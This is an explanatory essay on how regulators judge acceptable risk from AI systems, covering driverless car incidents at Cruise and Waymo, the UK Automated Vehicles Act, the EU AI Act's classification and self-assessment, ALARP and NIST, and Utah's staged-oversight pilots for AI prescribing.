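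Crash statistics could take decades to reveal this fault. A fleet that illegally passed 200 buses a year and hit a child on one pass in 10,000 would hit a child about once every 50 years, with no visible effect on its crash rate. If the fleet grew a hundredfold without a repair, it would hit two children a year. Human drivers also pass stopped buses, and Waymo's cars may do so less often per mile. If so, that would be a reason to keep the cars on the road during the repair, perhaps away from streets where buses are loading, but it would not make the repair less worthwhile.

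### Deciding before the failure rate is known

In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), Philip Koopman and Michael Wagner proposed a way to decide whether to release a driverless car before anyone can measure how often it kills people. They would base the decision on a feasible amount of testing, rigorous engineering, a strong safety culture and a commitment to learn from feedback on the road. A company could then release its cars with less statistical proof than a strict test would require, but it would have to monitor them more closely.

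The feedback comes from *safety performance indicators*, which measure whether the claims in a company's safety case are true in use. Suppose Cruise had claimed that its cars would stay still after a collision until someone knew what they had hit. As an indicator, Cruise could have counted every time a car moved too soon, including after clipping a traffic cone. Engineers might then have found the fault before it hurt anyone. Similarly, each illegal pass of a school bus after the update is evidence against the claim that the update works, even if no child is nearby.

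Cruise would have been a doubtful candidate under this approach. Koopman thinks its many incidents with emergency services were ample warning that it had removed its safety drivers too early. After the crash, its staff reportedly abandoned their incident plan as "too manually intensive". Remote operators had seen the car pull over with the woman underneath, but the managers handling the crisis did not learn of it until hours later.

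Regulators could see the trouble with emergency services, but most of the other evidence emerged only after Quinn Emanuel had collected 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. This is a serious weakness of positive trust balance, because a company with a poor safety culture is also likely to describe that culture inaccurately, so outsiders need access to the feedback. NHTSA's order required Cruise to report its mileage, software updates, traffic violations and safety benchmarks every 90 days, but this reporting would have been more useful before the crash.

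### The careful and competent driver

British law sets a stricter standard than the safety of the average driver. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must write safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make the roads safer than they would be without these vehicles.

Suppose average drivers have ten injury crashes over a given distance and careful, competent ones have five. A machine with seven would achieve a positive risk balance but fall short of the British standard. The standard can also apply to a single decision. A careful driver who had just hit someone would have stayed stopped, so by that standard it was unacceptable for the Cruise car to move again, however low its average risk.

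The Act deals with two other problems that arose in the American cases. An authorised vehicle must be able to drive with an acceptably low risk of committing traffic offences, so regularly breaking the rules would count against a car even if it hit no one. Companies also commit a crime if they give false safety information about their vehicles or, in circumstances the Act covers, withhold safety information.

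Turning the standard into a number is harder. Researchers can remove drunk drivers from the crash figures, but nobody records how many miles careful drivers travel. Regulators will probably have to rely on models of an attentive driver, as Waymo does in its collision-avoidance tests, and the result will depend on the reaction time they assume.

The standard was law in 2026 but not yet fully in operation. The government asked for evidence on the safety principles in 2025 and planned to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027. It also moved its planned small pilots of driverless taxi and bus services forward to spring 2026.

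### The cost of waiting

Every extra condition may delay a machine that would save lives. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *The Enemy of Good*, modelled American road deaths under different release policies. One policy allowed driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, and others waited until they were 75% or 90% safer. Waiting did not save lives in any of their long-run scenarios, and in some it led to more than half a million extra deaths. This is partly because the cars in the model improve faster once they are in use.

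Public caution could make the delay very long. Koopman and Widen cite a survey in which people would tolerate driverless cars four to five times as safe as human drivers but would broadly accept only cars a hundred times as safe. Refusing a car that is five times as safe means accepting four more deaths for every one it would have caused.

It is hard to know that a car is 10% safer. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, showing a 10% reduction in deaths with 95% confidence takes about 22 billion miles of driving. A company that releases its cars when it believes they are 10% safer is therefore relying on a prediction. If the prediction is wrong, early release also causes extra deaths, and the dead may include people who never agreed to the experiment.

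The harm from a pause also depends on the size of the fleet. If Cruise's 950 cars had each driven 50,000 miles a year, human drivers would have killed about 0.6 people a year over the same distance. Even perfect cars would have saved less than one life a year, so suspending them did little direct harm. The suspension could do much more harm if it delayed widespread use of driverless cars. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If driverless cars did a tenth of the driving and killed 10% fewer people per mile, each year of delay would lead to about 400 more deaths.

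Defenders of the technology are also right that single incidents are a poor guide to overall risk. Crashes involving robots attract far more attention than the thousands that people cause, and one serious crash in five million miles is little evidence of a fleet's average risk. Still, one crash can reveal a great deal about a fault. When a human driver drags a pedestrian, we learn almost nothing about how other people drive, but hundreds of Cruise cars shared the software that made the car in this crash pull over.

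That is a good reason to act on a single incident, but the response should be as narrow as the fault allows. In early 2026, Waymo was driving at a rate of about 200 million miles a year. By Waymo's own figures, human drivers covering that distance would have about 40 more serious crashes a year. Stopping the whole fleet over the school bus fault would therefore do more harm than restricting where it drives until the repair works, unless the fault proved far more dangerous than it has so far.

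## The EU AI Act and trustworthiness defined as acceptable risk

The European Union's AI Act is meant to promote "trustworthy" AI. It requires a company that supplies a program for a sensitive use to ensure that the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable. The Act covers programs that do very different jobs, from marking exams to ranking emergency calls, and does not require comparing them with people, whereas British law can hold driverless cars to the standard of a careful human driver because there are many drivers to compare them with. Critics object that the Act reduces trustworthiness to acceptable risk and lets the company decide what is acceptable.

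### Sorting AI by what it is for

The Act became law in 2024. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, sets out the amended text, which defines risk by the probability and severity of harm but sorts AI systems mainly by their use rather than by how often they fail.

| Group | Examples | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring, sexual images of real people made without their consent | Nobody may supply or use the system for this |
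| High-risk | Hiring, exam marking, policing, emergency calls, some medical devices | Risk management, testing, documentation, human oversight, conformity assessment |
| Transparency rules | Chatbots, image generators | Tell people that they are dealing with AI, mark generated content |
| Everything else | Spam filters, most video games | Very few |

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules that depend on what the models can do (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025).

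A system can count as high-risk in two ways under *Article 6*, as published by the European Commission. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that EU law already requires an outside body to assess. Or its use may be listed in Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration and justice.

The *provider*, usually the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name, can conclude that a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A program that transcribes emergency calls might qualify, but one that decides who gets the next ambulance would not. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. The provider must record its reasons before selling the system, and authorities can ask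 to see them. The Commission had until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines with examples, but its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out that May.

Because the Act sorts systems by use, a provider can find out which rules apply before anyone has measured how often its system fails. The sorting is also crude, because the Act, unlike the aviation rules, puts systems that mark exams in the same class as systems that assess emergency calls and sets no permitted failure rate for either.

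Aircraft and road vehicles are largely outside the scheme because they have their own safety laws, but officials must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when they write new rules under those laws. In July 2026, the EU moved machinery, which includes many industrial robots, into the same group through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

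The Omnibus also clarified that a component counts as a safety component if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce danger, or if its failure would endanger people or property. The second criterion matters because a component intended only to improve performance can still create a serious hazard, as Boeing's MCAS did.

### One system's route to the market

Suppose a company sells software that listens to emergency calls and ranks them by urgency, so that a dispatcher knows where to send the next ambulance. Annex III lists this use. Assume the software does not also count as a medical device, because it would then go through the assessment that device law requires.

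The company starts with risk management, which Article 9, as published by the European Commission, describes as a "continuous iterative process" lasting for the system's whole life. The company has to identify the foreseeable risks of using the software as intended and consider foreseeable misuse. The software might rank a heart attack too low because the caller has a strong accent or is a child, and Article 9 requires providers to specifically consider harm to under-18s. A busy dispatcher might also stop listening to calls that the software ranks low. The company should foresee this, given how people behaved in the experiments on robots and automated advice.

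It then has to reduce the risks, starting with the design, for example by training the software on a wider range of accents. For risks it cannot design out, it adds safeguards, such as an alert when the software is unsure. It must also give users the information they need and, where appropriate, training.

Article 9 requires that, after these steps, the remaining risk from each hazard and from the system as a whole "is judged to be acceptable". It does not specify who makes that judgment, but for this software it is initially the company.

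The company must also test the software before selling it, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The company sets these thresholds itself before seeing the results, and Article 9 requires only that they suit the intended purpose. Suppose it decides that the software may rank at most one life-threatening call in 1,000 as non-urgent. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 life-threatening calls without such a mistake. A less careful company could choose one in 100 and need only about 300 calls.

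Article 9 also does not require a comparison with how often dispatchers make the same mistake. Software that just meets the laxer limit would halve the number of life-threatening calls missed if dispatchers miss one in 50, while software that just meets the stricter limit would double the number if they miss one in 2,000.

Other articles require good training data, technical documentation, automatic logs, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The company then carries out a *conformity assessment* to show that the system meets all these requirements. Under *Article 43 Conformity Assessment*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, companies assess their own systems for every Annex III use except biometrics. They follow the procedure in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI*, checking their own quality management and documentation without any outside body.

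The other cases can involve a *notified body*, an independent assessor approved by a national authority. If the provider of a biometric system has fully applied the official technical standards, it can choose between self-assessment and assessment by a notified body. Otherwise, it must use a notified body. AI in regulated products follows the assessment procedure that already applies to the product.

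Finally, the company signs a declaration of conformity, registers the software in an EU database and attaches the CE mark, which the Act defines as the provider's indication that the system complies. An ambulance service could therefore rely on CE-marked software that nobody outside the company has examined. The service's own duties include appointing competent people to oversee the software and, as a public body, assessing its effect on fundamental rights.

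After the sale, the company has to monitor the software's performance and report serious incidents. If it makes an unplanned change that affects compliance, or changes what the software is for, it has to repeat the conformity assessment. Software that keeps learning in use can change without a new assessment as long as the company described and assessed those changes at the start.

### What applies in December 2026

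The company does not have to do any of this yet. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules because the technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. Other parts of the Act already apply, including the European Commission's powers over the most advanced models, which it has been able to use since August 2026.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original prohibitions, and a duty to promote staff understanding of AI |
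| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules, and enforcement of the duties on general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent or child sexual abuse material, and the deadline for older generative systems to mark their output |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III |
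| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The newest prohibition, on nudification apps, took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The Omnibus also weakened companies' duty regarding their staff's understanding of AI. They previously had to ensure that it was sufficient, but now only have to take measures to support it.

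High-risk systems already on the market when the rules take effect are exempt until their design changes significantly. Selling a single copy before the deadline exempts later copies of the same design. A program for screening job applicants that first went on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale to private employers for years without a conformity assessment. The exemption also gives the program's provider a reason to avoid major safety improvements, because a significant redesign would make the full rules apply. The call-ranking software would have to comply by August 2030 at the latest, because public authorities use it.

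### Acceptable to whom?

The best-known criticism of this approach is *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023), which addresses the Commission's 2021 proposal. It focuses on public services, where people often have no choice about relying on a machine. Someone who calls an ambulance, for example, cannot choose which software the city uses.

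Laux and colleagues argue that the proposed AI Act conflated trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk. It called for conformity assessments to ensure "a high level of trustworthiness", and these relied heavily on whether risks were acceptable. But people can have good reason to distrust a system that experts have approved. A group that officials have treated unfairly may reasonably give less weight to official credentials. Laux and colleagues mention that, after widespread criticism, Dutch authorities stopped using software to predict welfare fraud in marginalised neighbourhoods.

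This objection still largely applies to the final law, which keeps both the sentence about trustworthiness and the test of acceptable risk. It is a little overstated, because high-risk systems must also allow human oversight and come with clear information, however low the risk they actually pose. Still, a provider could meet every requirement without giving the people affected any reason to believe its account of the system.

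The objection that developers judge their own products also applies to the final law, which lets providers conclude that a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk. The 2021 proposal did not allow this. The final law's stated reason for making self-assessment the general rule, "at least in an initial phase", is that outside certifiers have little experience of these risks. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to other uses.

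Developers usually know most about how their systems fail. Laux and colleagues also describe the argument that experts should make such decisions because politicians and the public regularly misjudge the costs and benefits of new technology. They call this approach paternalistic, and point to arguments in political theory that people who know less about a risk should not have less say over it. Both sides are partly right, because the judgement combines two questions. The company is well placed to answer the technical question of how often the software misses a heart attack. Technical knowledge doesn't settle whether one miss in 1,000 is acceptable, and the company has a financial interest in the answer.

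Finally, they object that the proposal drew a single line between trustworthy and untrustworthy systems. They think institutions have to maintain trustworthiness through repeated checks, communication and accountability, and that it is futile to label a complex system trustworthy before anyone has used it. This objection is less fair to the Act as a whole, because the 2021 proposal already required risk management throughout a system's life and the final text also requires "regular systematic review". It applies better to the CE mark, which looks the same on a program with an excellent record as on one that has begun to fail, until the provider or an authority acts.

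Laux and colleagues also noted that the proposal defined roles for providers, users and authorities but none for the people an AI system makes decisions about. The final law applies to these "affected persons", who can complain to an authority and, for some decisions, demand an explanation. These rights help people after a system has harmed them but do not give them a say in how much risk is acceptable.

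### Whether acceptable risk produces trust

The EU also hopes that the Act will make people more willing to use AI. According to Laux and colleagues, studies of other technologies have found a strong correlation between people's trust in institutions and their perception and acceptance of risk, but it is less clear which causes which.

If trust comes before acceptance, people will accept the call-ranking software because they trust its regulators. The Act could then succeed only if people already trusted the Act and the institutions behind it. If acceptance comes first, people who are comfortable with the software will come to trust its regulators, so the results of using it will matter more than the certificate. Trust and acceptance could also both reflect a general attitude to the technology, in which case raising trust in the regulators might not affect acceptance.

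A survey that measures trust and acceptance at the same time cannot distinguish these explanations. In a better test, researchers would tell a random half of the participants that an independent body had checked the software, then see whether that half trusted the regulator more and accepted the risk more readily. Even this would show only how people respond to a description, and the robot experiments suggest that this can differ from what they do.

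Efforts to increase trust can also backfire. Laux and colleagues cite a British requirement for annual reports to Parliament on the use of animals in laboratories, which was meant to show that scientists were trustworthy but apparently only increased public mistrust. The reports were not necessarily a mistake, because people may have learned something they had good reason to dislike. By the same logic, the Act would do harm if it made people trust AI more without making AI better.

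### Relying on what someone else has checked

Ho and Caals (2024), in *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment of Trust*, read the law more favourably. They focus mainly on healthcare, where patients rely on many things that they cannot inspect, and nobody has time to investigate every person and device. In their view, the Act sets up an *epistemic environment of trust*, in which people can rely on a system because others have checked it.

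The EU AI Act divides the work of establishing trust between providers, the organisations that use AI, and public authorities. Each produces signs that a system deserves trust, which Ho and Caals call *proxies of trustworthiness*, and these vary with the system's risk class. A patient does not need to understand a program if it has met the requirements for its class and those requirements are good. An opaque program can be worth relying on if other safeguards make up for the lack of an explanation.

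This is a convincing defence of certification in general. Airline passengers already rely on certified computers they know nothing about, and Laux and colleagues accept that licensing and audits help strangers trust one another. But the defence works only if an untrustworthy system is unlikely to get the mark.

Suppose 80% of programs that rank emergency calls are sound, and every sound program gets a CE mark. If nine out of ten unsound programs also get one, a marked program has an 82% chance of being sound, so an ambulance service learns almost nothing from the mark. If only one in ten unsound programs gets one, the chance rises to 98%. Nobody knows which case is closer to self-assessment under the Act, because providers do not have to carry it out yet. Fines give providers some reason to assess themselves strictly. Authorities could measure how well self-assessment works by inspecting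 a random sample of marked systems and publishing the proportion that fail.

Ho and Caals think trustworthiness depends on more than paperwork. In their example, a patient may distrust a hospital with complete, up-to-date procedures because she doubts that the staff will follow them. They also think the standard proxies are inadequate for systems still on trial, either in the real world or in a *regulatory sandbox*, a controlled setting in which authorities let companies test new products. They say trust in these systems has to be participatory, with those involved helping to work out new proxies. This partly answers the charge of paternalism, but only for systems on trial.

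### How far a provider must reduce the risk

The 2021 proposal required providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. Taken literally, this means a provider could never stop reducing risks, because it could always run another test or add another backup. The legal scholars Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino considered the requirement unworkable if read narrowly. They preferred the European Parliament's draft amendments, which introduced a reasonableness standard and took costs and benefits into account.

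The final law requires providers to reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible", a softer phrase that still does not mention cost. Other parts of Article 9 leave room to consider cost. They limit the article to risks that a provider can "reasonably" reduce through design or information, and call for "an appropriate balance" when it chooses its measures. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* also emphasises proportionality, with stricter controls where the possible harm is more severe. Until courts or official guidance settle the matter, a provider cannot be sure when it has done enough.

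British safety law has a more developed answer, that risks must be *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP). In 1949, in a case about a miner's death, the Court of Appeal held that an employer may refuse a precaution only if the money, time or trouble it requires is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Employers must therefore take a precaution even when the sacrifice somewhat outweighs the benefit.

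Suppose the call-ranking software causes two deaths a year in a city of 200,000 people, and the authorities value preventing a death at £2 million. The company could make three changes, one after another.

| Change | Yearly cost | Further deaths prevented each year | Value of those deaths prevented | Cost divided by value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train the software on more accents | £500,000 | 1 | £2 million | 0.25 |
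| Have a separately built program check calls ranked low | £3 million | 0.5 | £1 million | 3 |
| Add ten more checking programs | £20 million | 0.1 | £200,000 | 100 |

An ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would require only the extra training. British law sets no fixed multiple for gross disproportion, but if the regulator used a multiple of ten, ALARP would also require the checking program. "As far as possible" would also require the ten extra programs, at £200 million for each death prevented. "Technically feasible" might require them too, if cost is irrelevant.

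ALARP is the most sensible of these standards for risks to life. It makes companies favour safety without requiring them to spend vast sums on tiny improvements. It also works alongside an upper limit on risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has suggested that an imposed risk of death above one in 10,000 a year is normally intolerable for members of the public, whatever it costs to reduce. Two deaths a year among 200,000 people is one in 100,000, so the software would be below that limit even before any changes.

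ALARP's weakness is that the company usually supplies the figures. If it estimated that the checking program would prevent 0.05 deaths a year instead of 0.5, the cost would be 30 times the benefit and the company could leave the program out. A regulator who lacked the company's data would struggle to prove the estimate wrong.

Putting a price on harm is also harder to defend when the harm is discrimination. Suppose the software handles one accent badly, 2,000 people in the city speak with it, and 0.1 of the two deaths a year occur among them. Their risk is one in 20,000, five times the city's average. Preventing those deaths is worth £200,000 a year, so ALARP with a multiple of ten would not require a £3 million repair. The group would be left with a much higher risk because it is small. The AI Act protects fundamental rights as well as safety, and the expert guidelines that preceded it treat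 some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute. The case for a standard that ignores cost is stronger for a fault like this.

But a strict standard can also lead to more deaths if it causes people to abandon a good machine. With the first two changes, the software would cause 0.5 deaths a year. If dispatchers working alone would cause four, and the city gave up the software because of the price of the ten extra programs, there would be 3.5 more deaths a year. Neither ALARP nor "as far as possible" compares the machine with the people it would replace, so a regulator would have to do so separately.

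### Characteristics without a threshold

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers a broader account of trustworthiness in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023. It describes trustworthy AI as valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, privacy-enhanced, and fair, with harmful bias managed. Organisations using the framework are supposed to assign responsibility for managing risk, work out the context in which a system will operate, measure its risks and then act on them.

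NIST treats trustworthiness as a set of characteristics rather than a single judgement about risk. It warns that these characteristics can conflict, as when protecting people's privacy makes a system less accurate, and that dealing with each one separately does not make a system trustworthy. A developer of the call-ranking software would have to ask whether dispatchers can understand a ranking and who is accountable for a mistake, as well as how many people might die. This is closer to what Laux and colleagues want trustworthiness to mean.

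However, NIST leaves organisations even more freedom than the AI Act does to decide how much risk is acceptable. It defines *risk tolerance* as an organisation's readiness to bear risk in order to achieve its objectives, and does not prescribe how much an organisation should tolerate. It does say that development and deployment should stop safely when the risk is unacceptable, for example when severe harm is already happening. The company selling the software might tolerate one missed heart attack in 100 and the ambulance service one in 1,000. The framework does not specify which rate to use, and the callers, who bear most of the risk, do not get to set one. The company could therefore accept too high a failure rate, like the firm that was liable for only part of the damage from a botched filing.

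One remedy would be for the company to estimate how often its software fails and for a public authority to set the permitted failure rate for each use after consulting the people exposed to the risk. Aviation regulators already set such limits for aircraft systems, though without much public consultation. The official technical standards under the AI Act could include similar limits, and providers that followed the standards would be legally presumed to comply. The delay to the high-risk rules leaves time to write these limits.

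Limits would be easier to set for some uses than others. An ambulance service can compare each ranking with what turned out to be wrong with the patient and measure how often its dispatchers make mistakes. An employer never finds out how well the applicants it rejected would have done the job, so nobody can directly count the good candidates a screening program turns away.

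## AI prescribing in Utah and oversight that loosens in stages

Under the EU AI Act, most of the checking happens before a system goes on sale. Utah has instead let AI programs start prescribing to patients, with doctors approving every prescription at first and checking fewer as the programs build up a record. One program, from Doctronic, renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. Another, from Nolla Health, has issued new prescriptions for acne since 5 October 2026. Nolla says it is the first in the United States to do so with a state regulator's permission.

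Prescribing normally requires a licence. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can adjust a rule for one AI product for a limited, supervised period, if the agency that regulates the industry agrees. Both companies have 12-month agreements, which state that Utah does not endorse their technology. The agreements allow the companies to run a test and do not establish that the programs are safe.

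### Narrowing the task

The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025, sets out how a renewal works. The patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The program compares this with a national record of prescriptions, then asks her what the drug is for, whether it is working, what else she takes and whether her health has changed. It either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers her to a doctor. It may not prescribe a new drug or change her treatment.

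The program can renew only the 192 drugs on an approved list, which excludes controlled substances such as opioids. This limits how much harm an error can do, even before anyone knows how often the program makes errors. A wrong renewal cannot supply opioids to someone addicted to them, and a patient who has taken a drug for years is unlikely to turn out to be allergic to it.

Nolla's program has no earlier prescription to rely on, so its task is narrower. It treats adults with mild to moderate acne, and Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, reports that it refers severe or complex cases to a human doctor. It can prescribe only drugs applied to the skin (KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). That rules out isotretinoin, a capsule for severe acne that can cause serious birth defects.

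Doctronic's list is much less uniform, including both a stool softener and apixaban, a blood thinner that can cause fatal bleeding. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) proposed removing flecainide, which controls heart rhythm, and asking patients about signs of bleeding before each renewal of a blood thinner. It also proposed blood tests for people taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic. The memo describes the list as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the proposed blood tests suggest that the original list was less cautious than this description.

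A drug list also limits only the harm caused by the drugs themselves. If Nolla's program mistakes a skin cancer for a stubborn spot, the delay in treatment may harm the patient even if the cream does not. Nolla's weekly check-ins offer some protection, because patients who do not improve go to a clinician.

### From every case to a sample

Both schemes then reduce the checking in three stages. The terms for Nolla come from the company's own account in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

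| Stage | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors approve every prescription before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients, with two doctors reviewing independently |
| Doctors review every prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to 500 patients |
| Doctors review a sample | 5–10% of renewals each month | 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every referral or side effect |

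Nolla's first stage must last at least four weeks and its second at least eight. To move on, the program needs 95% agreement with the doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. Doctronic's agreement lists what the company must measure, including how often doctors agree with the program, but sets no pass mark.

The 95% target is a reasonable way to catch a mediocre program. If doctors would agree with only 90% of its prescriptions overall, it would have about a 6% chance of scoring 95 or more out of 100. But the target counts a minor disagreement about the strength of a cream the same as a dangerous mistake. And in the first stage, doctors should stop dangerous prescriptions before they can cause an adverse event. A program could therefore propose five dangerous prescriptions in its first 100 and still meet both targets if doctors blocked all five. The state could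 refuse to let it continue, but it would be better to set a separate limit on serious errors in the AI's proposals, whether or not a doctor catches them.

### What a few hundred patients can prove

If reviewers count errors this way and find no serious ones, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the rate of serious errors. Fortune (2026) reports that Doctronic's founders thought tens of thousands of Utah patients could use their system in its first year, so the last column of the table is based on an assumed 20,000 patients a year for each program.

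| Patients reviewed without a serious error | Upper bound on the error rate | Serious errors a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla, first stage) | 3% | 600 |
| 500 (Nolla, first two stages) | 0.6% | 120 |
| 250 (Doctronic, first stage) | 1.2% | 240 |
| 1,250 (Doctronic, first two stages) | 0.24% | 48 |

The true numbers could be far lower, and for acne creams they probably are. If a wrongly chosen cream seriously harmed only one user in 100,000, there would be one such injury every five years. But the evidence for such a low rate would come from decades of experience with the creams, and 500 patients would be too few to confirm or refute it. The early stages are better at exposing common faults. A fault that affects one patient in 50 has an 87% chance of appearing at least once in the first 100 patients.

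Doctronic needs stronger evidence because some of its drugs are more dangerous. If each of the first 250 patients renews one drug, doctors will see an average of 1.3 renewals for each drug on the list. A drug that makes up one renewal in 500 has a 61% chance of not appearing among those 250. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes a stricter rule, under which doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. That would be a much better test, but the signed agreement requires only 250 patients in total.

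### Doctronic's first results

Before the launch, a state spokesperson cited company data in which the AI's recommendations matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases (Axios, *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions*, 2026). The figure apparently comes from a company study of 500 urgent-care appointments, which compared treatment plans rather than prescription renewals.

Agreement was lower in the pilot. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* summarises the first five months, when the program recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first doctor to review these recommendations agreed with 91% of them. A second doctor reviewed the cases where the first wanted more information, and at least one of the two approved 97% of the renewals.

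The 97% figure would meet Nolla's target, but the 91% figure would not. The lower figure is the fairer test because a second opinion sought only after a disagreement can raise the score but never lower it. A second doctor might have questioned some of the renewals that the first approved.

Even on the generous count, 3% of the recommended renewals were approved by neither doctor. At 20,000 requests a year, that would be about 430 renewals. Most would probably do little harm. In the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report after about three months, the worst disagreements were rated only "minor-to-moderate risk", and nobody had reported a serious safety incident. The sample was small, though, and the doctors worked with Doctronic. The state has since started an independent review. Seven months after launch, the program was still in its first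 stage.

The program also referred 28% of requests to doctors, who considered 31% of those referrals overcautious. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. This would save some patients an unnecessary delay, but would probably also approve some requests that a doctor should see. Such a change should restart the count of clean cases, as it should with aircraft software.

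### Errors that review can miss

The upper bounds assume that doctors notice every serious error. If they notice only half, the upper bound after a clean record in 500 patients is 1.2% instead of 0.6%. Doctors may also become less attentive after approving hundreds of sensible prescriptions.

Doctronic's doctors judge each renewal on the information that the AI has gathered, so even an attentive reviewer will miss some errors. If a patient taking apixaban forgets to mention that she has started taking aspirin, which adds to the risk of bleeding, and the program does not ask, both doctors may approve the renewal. A third doctor with the same file would be no more likely to catch the error. Utah could measure how often reviewers miss errors that the file does reveal by planting known errors among the cases for review. It could measure how often the file lacks important information by giving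 a random group of patients a full appointment with an independent doctor.

Other harms take longer to appear than the stages take to finish. Nolla could complete its first two stages in 12 weeks, and a patient who joined in the final week would have used her cream for only a few days. With long-term drugs, every renewal can look reasonable while the treatment slowly becomes wrong for the patient, for example because her kidneys are failing. So besides counting patients, the state also needs to know how many of them it has followed for six months or a year.

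Later patients may also differ from the first few hundred. The state's memo mentions an unknown "self-selection bias" among Doctronic's users. Redness is harder to see on dark skin, so a program that reads photographs could do worse there. If 20 of Nolla's first 500 patients had very dark skin and the program made no serious error with any of them, the upper bound on the rate of serious errors for that group would still be about 14%. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, hopes to extend the service to patients as young as 13, but a record built on adults would be weak evidence of how well younger patients describe their symptoms or follow instructions.

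Fadul says that Nolla tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch. Tests on stored cases can reveal errors that would not show up among a few hundred patients, but they do not show what happens after a prescription. Nolla Health's *AI Medical Interviewing and Diagnostic System Performance Evaluation*, a study registered in 2026, used existing medical images and partly synthetic patients, so it could not detect bad reactions to a prescribed cream.

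### Doctors' objections and the case for access

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot. They had learned of the pilot only after it went live. They argued that every refill requires a clinical decision about doses, side effects and whether the drug still works, and that patients who don't get one may stay on outdated treatment for years. Drug Topics (2026) quotes the objection that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, but the AI cannot.

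The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that medical professionals had vetted the scheme and that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. This is a good answer only for the first stage. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objects to the later stages, when human review becomes occasional. Mello (2026) is more favourable in *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* and calls the safeguards meaningful.

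The state's stronger reply is that the board compares the AI with a thorough consultation that many patients never get. According to the May memo, busy clinics often approve refills with little review of each one, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. The memo concedes a weakness in the comparison with pharmacists, since a pharmacist at least talks to the patient in person. It adds that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which Doctronic's program handles.

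For some patients, the alternative to AI prescribing is no treatment. The memo cites an estimate that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. In Medical Economics (2026), Doctronic gives the example of someone who runs out of blood-pressure pills, cannot see a doctor for three weeks and risks a stroke by skipping doses. Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal and $39 for a video visit with one of its doctors. Nolla's prices start at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

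How far this justifies a less reliable prescriber depends on what its users would otherwise have done. Suppose the AI's renewals seriously harm one patient in 1,000, a doctor's harm one in 2,000, and going without the drug harms one in 200. The AI then reduces harm overall only if more than one user in nine would otherwise have gone without. If nearly all of them would have seen a doctor, the AI increases harm overall, though it saves users time and money. Three months into the pilot, the state said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it had left most measurements of benefits for later stages. The state should start asking every user now what they would have done without the program.

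The argument from access is weaker for acne, since going a few weeks without a prescription cream rarely does serious harm. Nolla's best defence is that the risk is low as well. Its pilot also met less hostility at the start, because the state involved licensing board members in developing it.

### Who pays, and when doctors step back in

Doctronic's agreement makes the company responsible for monitoring its program and for claims against the state arising from the pilot. Utah will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal, as long as the doctor does not deal directly with the patient. Injured patients keep their right to sue.

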